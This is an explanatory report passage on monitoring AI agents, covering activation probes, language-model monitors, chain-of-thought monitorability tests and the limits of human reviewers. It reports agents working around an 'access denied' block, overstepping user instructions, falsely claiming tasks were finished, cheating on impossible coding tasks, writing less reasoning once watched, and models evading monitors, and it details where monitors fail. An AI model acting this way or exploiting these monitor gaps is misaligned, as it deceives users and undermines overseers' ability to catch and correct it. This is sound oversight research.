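Here x is the list of activations, w holds the probe's learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens before applying σ, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm.

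Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe can also catch things that a separate classifier misses. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an outside classifier's than two outside classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This fits Zanolini's finding that a different source of evidence can improve payment monitors more than another model can. The final system therefore scores suspicious exchanges with both the probe and a classifier, giving the probe 55% of the weight.

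Google DeepMind has used probes to detect users who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts and tested them on other kinds, including prompts of nearly a million tokens with a harmful request among large amounts of code. A standard probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of the very long ones. In the very long prompts, the harmful part was too small a share of the text to change the average much.

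The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to judge the same prompts.

| Type of prompt | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts: false alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions: false alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks: missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks: missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
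| Attacks that develop over several messages: missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks: missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another AI model disguised: missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither the probe nor Flash is better at everything, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also combined them, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the remaining prompts to Flash. The combination sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and made fewer errors overall than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

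The probe misses some attacks because Kramár and colleagues set its alarm threshold to limit false alarms. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because almost all real prompts are harmless. A company more worried about attacks could choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

Google has since drawn on this work to deploy probes in Gemini products. But these probes monitor only what users send, so the results do not show how well a probe would detect an agent that breaks a rule without being asked to.

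### Language models that read an agent's actions

A language model can read an agent's instructions and actions alongside a written rule, then judge whether the agent broke it. This is usually the most expensive kind of monitor, but also the most flexible, because a company can change the rule without training a new model.

Claude Code's check starts with a quick filter that is instructed to block when in doubt. A slower second stage is meant to clear the false alarms. Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

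With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so it may leave out violations that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a manager tells the office agent to "get the list to finance", a monitor could wrongly treat that as agreement to a public link.

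Other tests of the same product produced very different results. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. In a later study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers had inserted into 1,053 coding sessions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested it with artificial attacks. It missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave the product more information about the systems it was protecting.

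BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the stress test with the worst result, in which the check failed to stop 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, which made it hard to tell what the user had meant. Some actions never reached the AI check because fixed rules had already let them through, but the miss rate was still 70% among the actions that should have reached it.

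These results are compatible because the tests used different violations. A company that wants to know how well a monitor will protect its customer data should therefore test it on the ways its own agents might leak that data, including the ambiguous ones.

Giving a monitor more information does not always improve detection. Anthropic's monitor did worse on real cases of overstepping when it was given Claude's own messages and tool results. When given only Claude's actions, it missed the fewest violations but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to give it the user's messages and Claude's actions.

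### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI made the broadest attempt to measure what monitors gain from reading a model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave monitors different parts of the record and compared how well they could work out what a model had done. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), counts 13 evaluations across 24 environments. The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor except when comparing monitors.

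To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer without relying on the monitor. Guan and colleagues found three ways to do this.

In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, they might ask a multiple-choice question with and without a note that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model picks D much more often with the note, the note must have influenced some of its answers, and the monitor should be able to detect that. More realistic versions test whether a model judges a personal dispute differently when the user is one of the people involved, or gives different advice when it has the user's gender in memory.

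A process test uses maths and physics problems with only a few known solution routes, which experts list in advance. A model that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of these routes, so the monitor should find it in the model's reasoning.

An outcome-property test looks for behaviour that the result reveals. In one, researchers give a model a programming task designed to be impossible, and conclude that it cheated if its program passes all the automatic checks. Other tests instruct an agent to sabotage its work, without showing the monitor that instruction. These tests come closest to detecting real misconduct, because a model that takes a hint or uses a particular theorem, as in other tests, hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

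The basic score, called g-mean², combines both kinds of error:

g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that misses 10% of violations and has a 5% false alarm rate scores 0.855 (0.90 × 0.95). Flagging everything scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. Unlike overall accuracy, the score doesn't change just because violations become rarer, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, a company can't use it alone to work out how many of its alerts will be false.

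Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor gets a perfect detection score if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint, even if it picks the wrong ones. This standard can be too easy. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed at random, the hint caused 94% of the D answers. Process tests have no false alarm rate, because a model that gets the answer wrong may still have used a valid method and made an arithmetic error.

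Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, at every level of reasoning effort. The study charts this gap but gives no single overall figure. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. The study describes most models as "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable" when monitors can read their reasoning, but finds monitorability generally low when monitors can see only actions or very short reasoning.

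Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability and better monitoring, but this would take more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions about its work and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could monitor a stronger agent. The weaker monitor's results improved when it had more computation to reason before deciding, and they improved more steeply when it could also read the agent's chain of thought. This could help a company that can't afford to use its most capable model as a monitor, or doesn't want a model to check a copy of itself. It doesn't mean that enough computation would make a weak monitor as good as a strong one.

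Monitors that read the agent's reasoning did poorly when misconduct took little thought. In one group of tests, the agent's tools failed or the information it needed was missing, and it could mislead the user just by claiming that it had finished. Some of the agents that lied this way left no sign of it in their reasoning.

Reading the chain of thought helps monitors, but Guan and colleagues also found a few cases during training in which text in an agent's final answer fooled their monitors. Anthropic hides Claude's words from its monitor, but regards this method and reading the reasoning as complementary.

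### How far to trust these tests

Every monitor in the OpenAI study was an OpenAI model, which may have made OpenAI's agents look easier to monitor than other companies' agents. Some labels were also doubtful. In the sabotage tests, monitors often flagged agents that had tried to sabotage their work and failed. These flags were scored as false alarms, though many people would call them correct warnings. The researchers removed some of these cases.

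*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains a problem the researchers later found in their own method. The intervention tests had included any problem on which the hint seemed to have an effect. The researchers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and by chance the hint will seem to have an effect on about half of the problems where it has none. The tests then penalize a monitor for failing to detect an influence that did not exist.

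The corrected method uses 18 of each set of 30 runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible, and the other 12 to score the monitor. Because the runs are separate, a lucky result that gets a problem into the test can't also distort the score. The correction changed one of the study's findings. Monitors had seemed to get worse at detecting one model's deliberate wrong answers as its training progressed, but under the new method, the data from later in training are too unreliable to report.

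Outside critics reran some of the tests that OpenAI released and found further problems. Some of the "impossible" programming tasks can be done. The tests limit a program's length by dividing the length of a known solution by a random number, but that solution may be much longer than necessary. On a task with a 96-character limit, one AI model wrote a valid program in 93. The scoring counts this honest success as cheating and penalises a monitor that doesn't flag it. In the hint tests, the critics could use only 3% to 24% of the problems on average, depending on the model and the dataset, so two models' scores can be based on different questions.

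The critics still consider the tests a valuable start, and none of these problems is likely to account for the large, consistent gain from reading the chain of thought. But they are a good reason not to rely on small differences between models, or to treat a score as the share of real misconduct a monitor would catch.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record of a session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session ending. The system categorises any suspicious behaviour, rates its severity, and sends these cases to people.

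OpenAI's monitor covers more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. Over five months, it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. It raised no alerts at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as a coherent plan to deceive.

Some of the monitor's alerts led to improvements. In one case, an agent received an "access denied" message and tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less common but did not end them. The monitor was therefore useful even though nobody knows what share of violations it catches.

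OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. GovAI points out that this reveals little about the monitor's miss rate if employees notice only obvious cases. Suppose agents commit 100 violations, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are subtle, and staff report ten of the obvious ones. If the monitor catches all 20 obvious violations and 30 of the subtle ones, it has flagged everything that staff reported but missed half of the violations.

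Staff reports could be used to estimate the miss rate if they were a random sample of all violations, but even then many reports would be needed. A monitor that misses a quarter of violations still has about a 6% chance of catching all ten violations in a sample of ten.

For the same reason, the absence of top-level alerts could mean either that no agent schemed or that the monitor missed the scheming. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The monitor had a perfect result in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says that test was easier than real use in several ways.

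Planted violations would give a better estimate, provided they resemble what a real agent might do. GovAI recommends that companies report how many planted violations reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. The first figure is needed because a later filter can discard a correct flag before it reaches the reviewer.

A fall in alerts can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra triggered about half as many alerts for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, so some of the fall could be due to the monitor missing misconduct.

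A miss rate also applies only to the sessions a monitor covers. If OpenAI's monitor skips just under 0.1% of tens of millions of trajectories, it could miss tens of thousands. The skipped trajectories come mainly from custom or local setups, which may be riskier than average. The coverage gap was more serious in July 2026, when OpenAI did not use its current monitor on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

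Anthropic had a different gap in coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting intended for internal use stopped a classifier from blocking dangerous chats and from recording the ones it flagged. Finding those chats later required searching the original transcripts. The classifier gave no protection in those chats, regardless of how well it performed in tests.

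### Why rare violations produce so many false alarms

False alarms already outnumbered real violations in the earlier example of the office agent, and the imbalance grows as violations become rarer. Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions a year, and 100 of them contain a serious violation. A monitor catches 90% of the violations and has a false alarm rate of only 0.1%. It flags 90 real violations, along with about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless sessions. The share of alerts that are real is:

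90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would have to read about 112 alerts to find one real violation. At five minutes each, reading all of the roughly 10,000 alerts would take about 840 hours. By the end, the reviewer might well expect every alert to be false. Tech Policy Press notes the same problem in computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss the important ones.

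The company could try to solve this with a more precise monitor. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. Confirming that rate would take a test on about 330,000 harmless sessions without a single false alarm, far more sessions than most published tests include.

A second check on the flagged sessions is usually more practical. In the Claude Code figures, the second stage kept about 89% of the violations that the first stage had caught, but only about 5% of the false alarms. As a rough guide, the same rates at the invented company would leave 80 real violations and about 470 false alarms. About one alert in seven would then be real, and the reviewer would need about 46 hours instead of 840.

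The second check reads only about 0.1% of sessions, so even if it cost 50 times as much per session as the first, it would add only about 5% to the total cost. But it can't recover the ten violations that the first check missed, and in this example it wrongly dismisses another ten.

With a second check in place, the company could make the first one more sensitive. Suppose the first check now catches 98% of violations, with a false alarm rate of 1%, and the second performs as before.

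| Arrangement | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| First stage, then second check | 80 | 20 | 470 | 15% |
| More sensitive first stage, then second check | 87 | 13 | 4,700 | 1.8% |

The last arrangement catches seven more violations than the second but produces ten times as many false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation does. It might be worthwhile for catching a leaked customer list but would not be for catching a badly formatted report.

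The second check's results on ordinary sessions may overstate how well it works in practice, because the only harmless sessions it receives are those the first check has flagged. If it shares the first check's weaknesses, it may uphold most of the false alarms. A company should therefore test it on flagged sessions.

Anthropic searched in this way in 2026 for cases in which its models had reached the open internet from tests or training. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The search led back to four incidents, or about one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. People could not have read all the flagged transcripts, and having Claude read all 481 million would have cost far more than having it read only those flagged.

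Anthropic already knew about all four incidents. Finding them again is a useful check on the method, but like agreement with staff reports, it doesn't show how many other incidents the search might have missed. An earlier, narrower search left out a whole set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't discover an incident from January until August.

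## Will monitors keep working as AI systems become more capable?

Most published detection rates come from tests on models that were fairly easy to monitor. Those models wrote down much of their reasoning, in language that people can read, and mostly behaved the same way whether or not a monitor was watching. Later models may not share these properties, and tests in 2026 suggest that all three are weakening.

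Losing access to models' written reasoning would probably weaken monitors most. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that access to GPT-5's reasoning raised monitors' detection rate for hidden tasks by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and monitors already caught it very often without them.

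### Why models think out loud

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organisations warned that models' written reasoning might not remain a useful source of evidence for monitors. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), explains that models sometimes have to write their reasoning down, and tend to do so even when they don't have to.

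Models need to write out long reasoning because of the Transformer, the design behind almost all leading models. A Transformer produces text one token at a time, and for each token it passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on the computation behind earlier ones, but a result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as written text. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of a model's 100 layers performs one step of reasoning. A problem that takes 1,000 steps in a row then needs at least ten passes through the stack, so the model has to write at least nine tokens before its answer.

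If the worst harms take long planning, some of that planning should appear in the text. But a monitor might not recognise it, because the text could contain only the harmless-looking steps, or a model could use ordinary words with private meanings. So far, models mostly use words as people do, probably because they learn language from human writing.

Models' tendency to write out more reasoning than a task requires is less dependable. An office agent doesn't need written reasoning to choose a public sharing site, but it may well write a line about the choice anyway. A later model could stop writing such lines without losing any ability.

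Korbak and colleagues describe several ways in which training could make a model's written reasoning less informative. Reinforcement learning rewards good results whether or not the reasoning is readable, so the reasoning could drift away from ordinary English as developers do more of this training. Developers might also reward reasoning for being short or looking safe. Even if they reward only the final answer, training it to look good can change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues also warn about new architectures that would let models reason at length without writing anything.

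### Five sources of evidence

*Loss of Oversight*, UK AISI's May 2026 report, extends the question beyond written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and examined five sources of evidence about what an AI system is doing.

| Source | Why it is useful now | How it could degrade |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Many harmful actions look harmful, and models have limited ability to game tests | Tasks become too complex for people to judge, or models behave well only when they recognise a test |
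| Chain of thought | Models reason in readable text | Models reason internally, or control what they write |
| Internal activity | Researchers can match some activations to ideas that people understand | Models develop concepts that people don't share |
| Memory | Agents keep notes and exchange messages in text | Agents store memories as numbers, or keep learning while in use |
| Honesty training | Models can learn to admit misconduct | Models are honest in training but not in use |

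The report lists more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and they could compound. If an agent reasoned internally and also stored its memories as numbers, investigators would have very little to read after an incident. Taylor and colleagues consider each pathway uncertain but expect oversight overall to get worse unless developers act. Their ratings cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research, so they don't apply to systems far more capable than people. UK AISI adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on, so some of the decline could go unnoticed.

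The experts disagreed about how much of this will happen. Some expected architectures that reason internally to replace today's text-based reasoning, and others didn't. They also disagreed about "honeypots", test scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. A model that recognises a honeypot may behave well only there, so good results could be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The experts were also divided on whether honesty training will carry over from training to real use. Many thought that, with enough work, it could become a main method of oversight as models need to write less, which would matter more if internal reasoning does replace text.

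UK AISI judged that existing oversight techniques still largely worked on the models available in May, and Taylor, in a personal comment, called current oversight "Not great, not terrible".

### What tests found by December 2026

UK AISI then measured these properties in new models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published in December, Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

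Researchers have measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. They find the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time and express it as the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached about 6, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

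Other estimates also suggest a large jump, but not a precise figure. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document released with the model in September, gives an earlier UK AISI estimate of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tests and put the time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra got almost everything right on ten of the tests, so there were too few hard problems to show where it starts to fail. A direct calculation from the short-answer tests gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary harder tests, assumed Astra would fail them all, and got about 19 minutes. That estimate depends on the assumption, but Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5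 doesn't. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5.

Few people expected this so soon. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study listed by the research programme MATS, found that the figure had doubled roughly every year for six years. The study predicted that leading models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Three months later, Astra had probably passed the 2028 forecast and perhaps the 2030 one.

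Solving a 40-minute maths problem differs from planning a crime for 40 minutes, though. A 50% success rate is also poor for a plan in which one mistake would expose the agent. With the imaginary tests included, Astra's figure falls from about 19 minutes at a 50% success rate to about a minute and a half at 80%.

Commenters on the estimate disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that a few minutes is enough for a person to look for a harmless-looking way to start an escape, and that an agent could think for that long repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that even an hour isn't enough for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, but still found the trend extremely concerning.

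Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. Longer reasoning was harder to control. These tests measure whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning. UK AISI's report gives no figures on how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use.

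Some evidence suggests that models also adapt to being watched. OpenAI found in one test that Astra wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor would read it. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, though this doesn't mean that it behaved differently. When researchers told models to misbehave in simulations, recent models escaped detection more often than earlier ones, especially when the monitor saw only part of the record.

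### The dispute over the cause

Shortly before Astra's release, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in part of the model. Information passes through some layers more than once before the model writes the next token, which saves computing power but also allows more reasoning between tokens. In the simplified example, going through all 100 layers four times would allow 400 steps per token, so the 1,000-step problem would need only two written intermediate results instead of nine.

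OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability to Astra's greater intelligence and denies that the architecture or any direct training pressure on the reasoning was responsible. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that OpenAI used only a little recurrent depth, but doubts that intelligence explains the whole drop. The drop was larger than earlier trends suggested and was concentrated in tests where honest reasoning would count against the model. OpenAI's own research in March had also found that more reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, yet Astra has much more control than its predecessors.

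Some people on opposite sides of the debate had signed the 2025 warning together. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, who called Astra's ability to solve hard maths problems without visible reasoning "extremely concerning". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that confused reporting would start "a race into unmonitorability", because competitors might give up readable reasoning if they believed OpenAI had.

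What developers can do depends on why a model has become harder to monitor. They can avoid an architecture or correct a mistake in training, but if greater intelligence alone makes models harder to monitor, the problem will affect every company that builds a sufficiently capable model. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than earlier versions, which is some evidence of a wider trend. But this doesn't settle the cause, because competing companies may change their training in similar ways.

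### Why the evidence for durability can also be right

Guan and colleagues, who built OpenAI's monitorability tests, found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale they tested. In the March study, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to interpret and monitor. UK AISI was measuring something different, which is why its findings seem to contradict these.

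Guan and colleagues examined reinforcement learning as one possible reason models become harder to monitor, while UK AISI compared successive models that may differ in size, data, architecture and training. So a new model can be harder to monitor than an old one even if reinforcement learning had no effect. A result at one scale may also not hold at a larger one.

Much of Astra's decline came from writing less. When OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on reasoning of similar length, most of the difference disappeared, although in a few tests Astra's reasoning was still less clear or less faithful to what it did. With invented numbers, suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations when a model reasons at length and 50% when it reasons briefly. An old model reasons at length in 80% of cases and a new one in only 30%. The monitor's overall detection rate is:

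old model: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 50% = 82%

new model: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 50% = 62%

The monitor is as good as before at each reasoning length, but it misses about twice as many violations overall. A study that compared only reasoning of the same length would not show the large decline that a study of the whole model would find.

UK AISI also mostly measured abilities that could help a model avoid detection, and in September it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. OpenAI found that monitors did far better when they saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, and that Astra apparently couldn't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the danger is probably limited mostly to misconduct that takes little reasoning. That may be too optimistic because a model can write notes that help with a forbidden task without mentioning the task, as *Astra is hard to monitor*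 points out.

METR found that more capable models were better both at monitoring and at evading monitors. When the monitor couldn't read the agent's reasoning, the chance of detection seemed to depend on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. A company that upgrades its office agent but keeps last year's monitor should therefore expect to catch less. Upgrading the monitor as well would help, though it still couldn't read reasoning that the agent didn't write down.

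### Keeping the reasoning readable

One response is to avoid training that rewards a model for reasoning that looks good. This is hard because the pressure can be indirect. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to find cheating in its training tasks and fixes each task where the monitor catches some. After several rounds, most of the remaining cheating may be the kind the monitor can't detect. Showing reasoning to users lets them report problems, but it can also tempt a company to train the reasoning to avoid embarrassment. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation about showing it. They also don't want a complete ban on training the reasoning, since some forms of such training might make models much safer while making them only slightly harder to monitor.

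Another approach is to measure monitorability and publish the results. The 2025 paper recommends that developers report their tests when they release a model and use the scores in their decisions. For example, if monitorability falls during training, a developer could release an earlier version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but makes its reasoning much harder to read.

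OpenAI published unfavourable results for Astra but released the model anyway. Outsiders can also struggle to check such results. When UK AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from some long runs. European rules may help a little. As TNW explains, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send its AI Office a report on each model, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. But these samples can't reveal reasoning that a model did internally.

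Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organisation, also wants companies to report on architecture. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have them measure "opaque serial depth", which is roughly how many reasoning steps in a row a model could take without writing anything readable. In the simplified example, it was 100 for the ordinary model and 400 for the looped one. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, and could interview staff instead of seeing the design. The reports would also cover unreleased models that were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports could reveal a risky design while it is still fairly easy to abandon.

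Depth measures what an architecture allows, not what a model has learned to do with it. If OpenAI is right that intelligence caused Astra's decline, a depth figure alone would have given little warning. Redwood also proposes checking whether a change improves a model's ability without written reasoning much more than its overall ability. This check would detect a shift towards internal reasoning whatever its cause. Companies would also have to explain publicly how they weigh performance against monitorability.

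A company may still give up readable reasoning because it fears competitors will. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls the disadvantage of keeping it the "monitorability tax". One example, from Guan and colleagues' study, is the extra computing power a smaller model uses when it reasons for longer. If the tax is small, voluntary agreements between companies might be enough. A large tax would probably require laws or international agreements, with a way to check compliance.

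### Translating internal activity into text

If models stop writing down their reasoning, monitors could try to read it from the models' activations. A probe can detect only what researchers choose in advance, such as whether a conversation concerns a cyberattack. More ambitious tools translate activations into a written description of what the model is processing. Such a tool might reveal that the office agent regards a sharing site as public, even if the agent never wrote this down and nobody trained a probe to detect that mistake.

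It is hard to know whether a tool has translated a model's activations into language correctly. People can't read activations directly to check, so a fluent description could be wrong or leave out the important part. Researchers can test a tool on models whose hidden behaviour they already know, but the tool may do worse on a new model. It may also fail on concepts that have no good equivalent in human language, and the experts in *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about how common those will be.

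In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum judged that methods for reading a model's internal activity could eventually work as well as monitoring its written reasoning, or better, but did not yet do so. It therefore counted the loss of readable reasoning as a serious disadvantage of architectures that reason internally. Anthropic reported in December 2026 that it already uses these methods in its monitoring but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

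OpenAI also concludes, in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning, and it is investigating monitors that use activations. The Stack reported that when Astra came out, Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 warning who later joined OpenAI, said monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

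## What human reviewers add and where they fail

As models write down less of their reasoning, companies may rely more on people to catch what monitors miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which already relied mainly on human evaluation. People can contribute things that a monitor can't, but experiments suggest that they are poor at approving one action after another, a job they are often given.

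### What a person can contribute

A person may know things that aren't in the record. Anthropic describes a user who told Claude to "cancel my job". Claude searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A monitor can flag deleting a job as risky, but only the user knows which job they meant. Anthropic's monitor fails most often on questions like this.

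People can also settle cases that a rule leaves open, such as whether the office agent may send overdue accounts to an outside accountant. They have more authority than a monitor, which can block an action or end a run. A manager can cancel the project, cut the agent's access or warn customers.

Finally, a person can take responsibility. *Better together* (2025), an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that involving people would remain a "normative and political choice" even if software could do all the oversight. That is a good reason to make someone answerable for an agent, but being answerable doesn't make them more likely to notice an error.

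According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, effective oversight needs a detectable error, an overseer who can identify it, and an intervention that works. Suppose the office agent posts a customer list on a public site. A reviewer who sees only "upload complete" can't detect the error. One who sees the address but doesn't know that the site is public can't identify the error, and one who reads the log three days later can't prevent the harm.

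Some of the most useful supervision happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers limited what agents could do and planned the work with them, in addition to watching the agents and reviewing their results.

### Automation bias

Green (2021) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as did the people who overlooked circuit-board defects that a robot had left unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

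Commission errors can be very common, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The figures don't show how many errors radiologists make in practice, because the suggestions came from the researchers and a good product would be wrong less often.

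People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose ChatGPT answers were correct.

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI, some a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

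Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when an AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although always following the AI would have earned most of them more money. The AI still influenced which gender they favoured. Participants without an AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore not enough, because they may reject good advice and still absorb a bias. In later interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

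### Rare problems and false confidence

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked at images of white blood cells and decided which were cancerous. The students knew what share of each batch was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and they missed a smaller percentage when the share was higher.

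Adding more reviewers and taking a majority vote didn't help at 10%. If each person correctly identifies a cancerous cell with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.489, this gives 0.484, so three people do slightly worse than one. A company could instead act whenever even one reviewer objects, which would catch more violations but also stop more harmless work.

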